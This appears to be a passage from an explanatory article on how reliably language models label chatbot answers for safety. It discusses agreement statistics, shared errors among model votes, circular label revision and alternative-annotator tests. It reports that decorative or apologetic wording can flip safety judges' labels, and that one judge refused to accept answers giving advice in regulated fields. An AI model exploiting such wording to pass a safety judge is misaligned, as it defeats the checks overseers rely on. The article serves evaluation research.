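The researcher writes a prompt containing the guidelines, the item and the allowed classes, and asks for an answer in a fixed format that a program can read. Setting the model's randomness to zero makes it more likely to give the same item the same label each time. People then label a sample of the items, and the researcher measures how often the model's labels match theirs.

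For the IndicSafe benchmark, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave GPT-4o each prompt and a chatbot's answer, and asked it for one of four labels and a short explanation. Two of the labels' one-sentence definitions overlap. "Safe" includes an appropriate refusal, and "refusal" means a clear refusal, so an answer that declines to teach shoplifting fits both. GPT-4o labelled such an answer "refusal", but it chose "safe" for an answer that discouraged the user from burning down a house. The human annotators' guidelines had the same overlap, so some of their disagreements with GPT-4o probably came from the definitions.

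### What moderate agreement can show

Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the IndicSafe labels. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) averaged 0.64 between GPT-4o and people, and was 0.67 between people. It was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and Hindi (0.69), and lowest for deliberately ambiguous prompts (0.56) and Nepali (0.57). GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, which is a reason to treat it as one more annotator, though this doesn't show how often it was right.

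The table compares three other labellers with a hypothetical annotator who labels 90% of answers correctly, assuming that harmful and harmless answers are equally common.

| Compared with the annotator | Correct labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator, whose mistakes are independent | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| A model that is never wrong | 100% | 90% | 0.80 |
| A model that makes exactly the same mistakes | 90% | 100% | 1.00 |

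When kappa is measured against an annotator's labels, a perfect model scores lower than one that copies the annotator's mistakes. If people are unreliable, comparing a model's labels with theirs can reveal a very bad model, but it can't reliably distinguish a good model from one that makes the same mistakes they do.

Reading the disagreements is more informative. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 answers and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 safe ones that it had labelled unsafe. If the same rates held for all 60,000 answers, about 23% would actually be unsafe, rather than the published 18.7%.

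Labelling mistakes can also distort comparisons between languages. When chatbots answered the same prompt in 12 languages, all 12 answers got the same label only 12.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the chatbots' safety varies with language. But if a chatbot were equally safe in every language and GPT-4o mislabelled a random 10% of its answers, all 12 labels would be right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). GPT-4o probably makes similar mistakes on translations of the same answer, which would reduce this effect, but some of the apparent inconsistency must come from the labelling.

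### Yes-or-no answers and harm scores

For MME-Safety, Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority labels of 35 annotators, who each judged 20 answers. Agreement on the eight yes-or-no questions ranged from 88% to 99%. GPT-4o and the majority agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer contained harmful content, with a kappa of 0.72.

An 8% disagreement rate matters little when one chatbot is far more harmful than another, but it makes close rankings doubtful. The three least harmful chatbots gave harmful answers 11.3%, 11.9% and 12.8% of the time. If GPT-4o mislabels one chatbot's style of answer slightly more often than another's, the ranking of these three could be wrong.

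GPT-4o also scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 10. People use such scales differently, so the researchers used the scores to rank the answers and tested whether people agreed with GPT-4o about which answer was more harmful. They agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

Like any comparison, the human check confirms the order of the scores but not their level. It therefore gives no reason to trust the benchmark's average scores for each chatbot's harmful answers, which range from 4.8 to 6.9, as absolute measures of harm.

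### Models agree with one another more than people do

Wang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the crowdworkers who labelled their election posts. The table shows average kappas.

| Category | Between two models | Between two people | Vote of three models against majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
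| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 | – |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The last column has no figure for sensationalism because the published figures are inconsistent. The kappas for people are averages over batches of only 25 posts, which makes them unstable for rare categories such as satire. But raw agreement was also higher between models than between people, for example 91% against 83% for conspiracy.

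The models' votes matched the human majority better than two people matched each other. This doesn't prove that models judge better than people, because a majority of three contains fewer careless mistakes than one person's labels. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human majority, so they seem to share an interpretation of the categories that people don't. That interpretation could follow the guidelines more closely than people's does, or it could be a mistake the models share.

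### Why a vote doesn't remove shared mistakes

If three models each mislabel 20% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single model.

Models from different companies learn from similar text, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

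k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding any number of similar models could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Nine language models voting together labelled 72.0% of 1,000 items correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two further datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Neither voting weighted by accuracy nor the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates, recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

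People disagreed strongly about a third of Kohli's items, so some of the models' "mistakes" were defensible minority opinions. Questions about Colombian law have clearer answers, but models showed the same pattern there. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

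Neither test was about harm, but Wang and colleagues found something similar with election posts, where the votes of five models agreed with people slightly less than the votes of three did. Repeating one model's vote helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors in repeated votes by the same Qwen model were correlated at 0.94 or higher.

Using both people and models can still catch more errors if they make different mistakes. A language model might well have caught the danger of taking simvastatin with grapefruit juice, which the three annotators in the earlier example missed. When a model disagrees with unanimous annotators, the text is therefore worth checking again.

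### Revising the labels with the models' answers in view

A human check loses its independence if the annotators see the model's answers before they settle on their own. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, created a benchmark from screenshots of conversations with Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. They built and used it as follows:

1. Three models screened 43,851 conversations. Three more models then judged the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged as unsafe.
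2. The researchers selected conversations that at least four of the six models had flagged. After cleaning, 2,123 remained.
3. One annotator put each conversation into one of nine classes, such as manipulation, self-harm or no harm.
4. Twenty models, including the original six, labelled the same conversations. The kappa between their most common answer and the annotator's label was 0.59.
5. The annotator went back over the labels with the models' answers in view and produced the final version.
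6. The researchers scored the same 20 models against the final labels. GPT-4o did best, with about 86% accuracy.

Only the 0.59 measures agreement before the annotator saw the models' answers. Suppose the annotator and the models' vote had disagreed on 30% of the conversations, and the annotator changed half of those labels to match the vote. Agreement would rise from 70% to 85%. The annotator might change some labels to correct oversights and others only because all 20 models gave the same answer. Agreement would rise by the same amount either way, so the rise can't count as independent support for the models.

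The revision also favours models that usually vote with the majority. If only one model correctly labelled a conversation harmless, but the annotator accepted the majority's label of "manipulation", its answer would be counted as an error.

The screening also removed conversations that the first models wrongly classified as safe before the annotator could see them, so the benchmark can't measure how often models miss such cases. Nor can it measure how often models raise false alarms in ordinary conversations, because several models had already flagged every harmless conversation it includes. Mistral Medium 3, for instance, flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations.

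Ren and colleagues could have avoided the circularity in step 5 by giving the disputed conversations to a second annotator who hadn't seen any predictions. They could also have published each model's accuracy against the original labels, so readers could see how much the revision mattered.

### The same content in a different style

Researchers can also test a model's labels without deciding which are right, by changing an answer's style but not its meaning and checking whether the label stays the same. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding one decorative sentence changed 8% to 20% of the labels given by some safety judges, which are models that label answers for harm. One guard model was unaffected, while a sentence presenting the answer as course material changed 12% of another's labels. The paper recommends publishing the rate of changed labels next to any safety score.

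An apology can have an even larger effect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which apologetic wording reversed up to 98% of a judge's safety preferences. That figure is for comparisons between answers, so it may not apply to labels.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests whether a judge's label stays the same when an answer is reformatted or paraphrased. A judge that always gave the same label would pass those tests, so the paper also reverses the answer's meaning and checks that the label changes.

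Judges may also ignore the guidelines they receive. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave 13 models different definitions of safety and found that most kept to their own. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Haiku labelled most answers in one group unsafe because it applied a rule that language models shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, which other judges didn't apply. A team whose policy allows general medical information would need to check that its judge follows the policy, preferably on items where the policy conflicts with how the model usually labels.

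### Tests for replacing an annotator

No particular accuracy or kappa shows that a model is good enough to replace people, since even a good annotator often disagrees with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

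1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with that annotator.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
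4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of them.

Suppose Ann labels an answer harmful, while Bob, Cath and the model label it safe. With Ann set aside, the model agrees with both Bob and Cath, and Ann agrees with neither, so the model wins. With Bob set aside, he and the model each agree with Cath but not Ann, so they tie.

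The size of the allowance is a value judgement. With an allowance of 0.2, a model with a share of 0.70 could pass when compared with an expert whose share is 0.85. That might be acceptable for sorting film reviews but not for finding dangerous medical advice.

In the 2025 study, all six models passed for sensitivity when rating emotional support for young queer people, but none passed for four of the other nine qualities. A team that wants to replace annotators with a model should therefore test it on each question separately.

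Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the need for the same people to label every item. Their method draws three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures how much agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) changes. It repeats this with many random samples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than

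0.1 × (1 − alpha among people).

The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 35% of the model-dataset pairs passed. This rose to 47% when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, although picking the best afterwards gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. All 11 text models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate speech dataset with the default prompt.

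Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because even random labels can pass. If one of three annotators labels at random, only one of the three pairs still agrees better than chance, so alpha falls by about two thirds. That drop is smaller than the permitted loss when alpha starts below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random labels began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In the election study, people's alpha was only 0.18 for hate speech, 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire.

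A model can also pass the test for annotators as a whole but fail it for a particular group of them. On the DICES chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test used all the annotators. When Omar and colleagues ran it separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed for every group. The other three failed for Latino annotators.

One dataset, of small pictures, had independent correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, and here they were right about 94% of the pictures. The test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with people.

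### Dividing the work

The case for using models is strongest when there is a lot of text. In the election study, crowdworkers took about 28 seconds per post, so labelling all 97,696 posts once would have taken one person about 760 hours. By the study's estimates, that would have cost roughly $12,700, compared with $140 for GPT-4o. Models also spare people reading most of the disturbing material.

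People still have to set the standard, because a model can't settle whether a company should allow jokes about refugees. They also need to decide disputed items and audit the model's work.

In a common mixed design, the model labels the items it is confident about and people label the rest. For example, a model might be confident about 8,000 of 10,000 answers and get 3% of them wrong, but get 25% of the other 2,000 wrong. If people label those 2,000 with a 10% error rate, the total number of errors falls from 740 to 440, and people label only a fifth of the answers. Kohli describes Trust-or-Escalate, which uses one model's confidence to decide when to involve people and comes with mathematical guarantees.

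Disagreement between models is a less reliable signal. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but 29 of those labels were wrong. Sending only the disagreements to people would have given them 681 items to label and missed those 29 mistakes. *JABER* (2026) therefore treats agreement as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and weighs both explanations as it collects further judgements.

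Whatever rule a team uses, it should also have people label a random sample of the confident items without seeing the model's answers. If people checked 400 of the 8,000 confident labels above, they would find about 12 mistakes and could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. They could also use the sample to correct the overall harm rate. If the model flags 12% of all answers, but in the sample it flags 11% and people flag 14%, adding the three-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

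The correction reduces the number of human labels a team needs. However, Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved it can't save more than half of them when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This is usually the case when a developer tests its most capable model.
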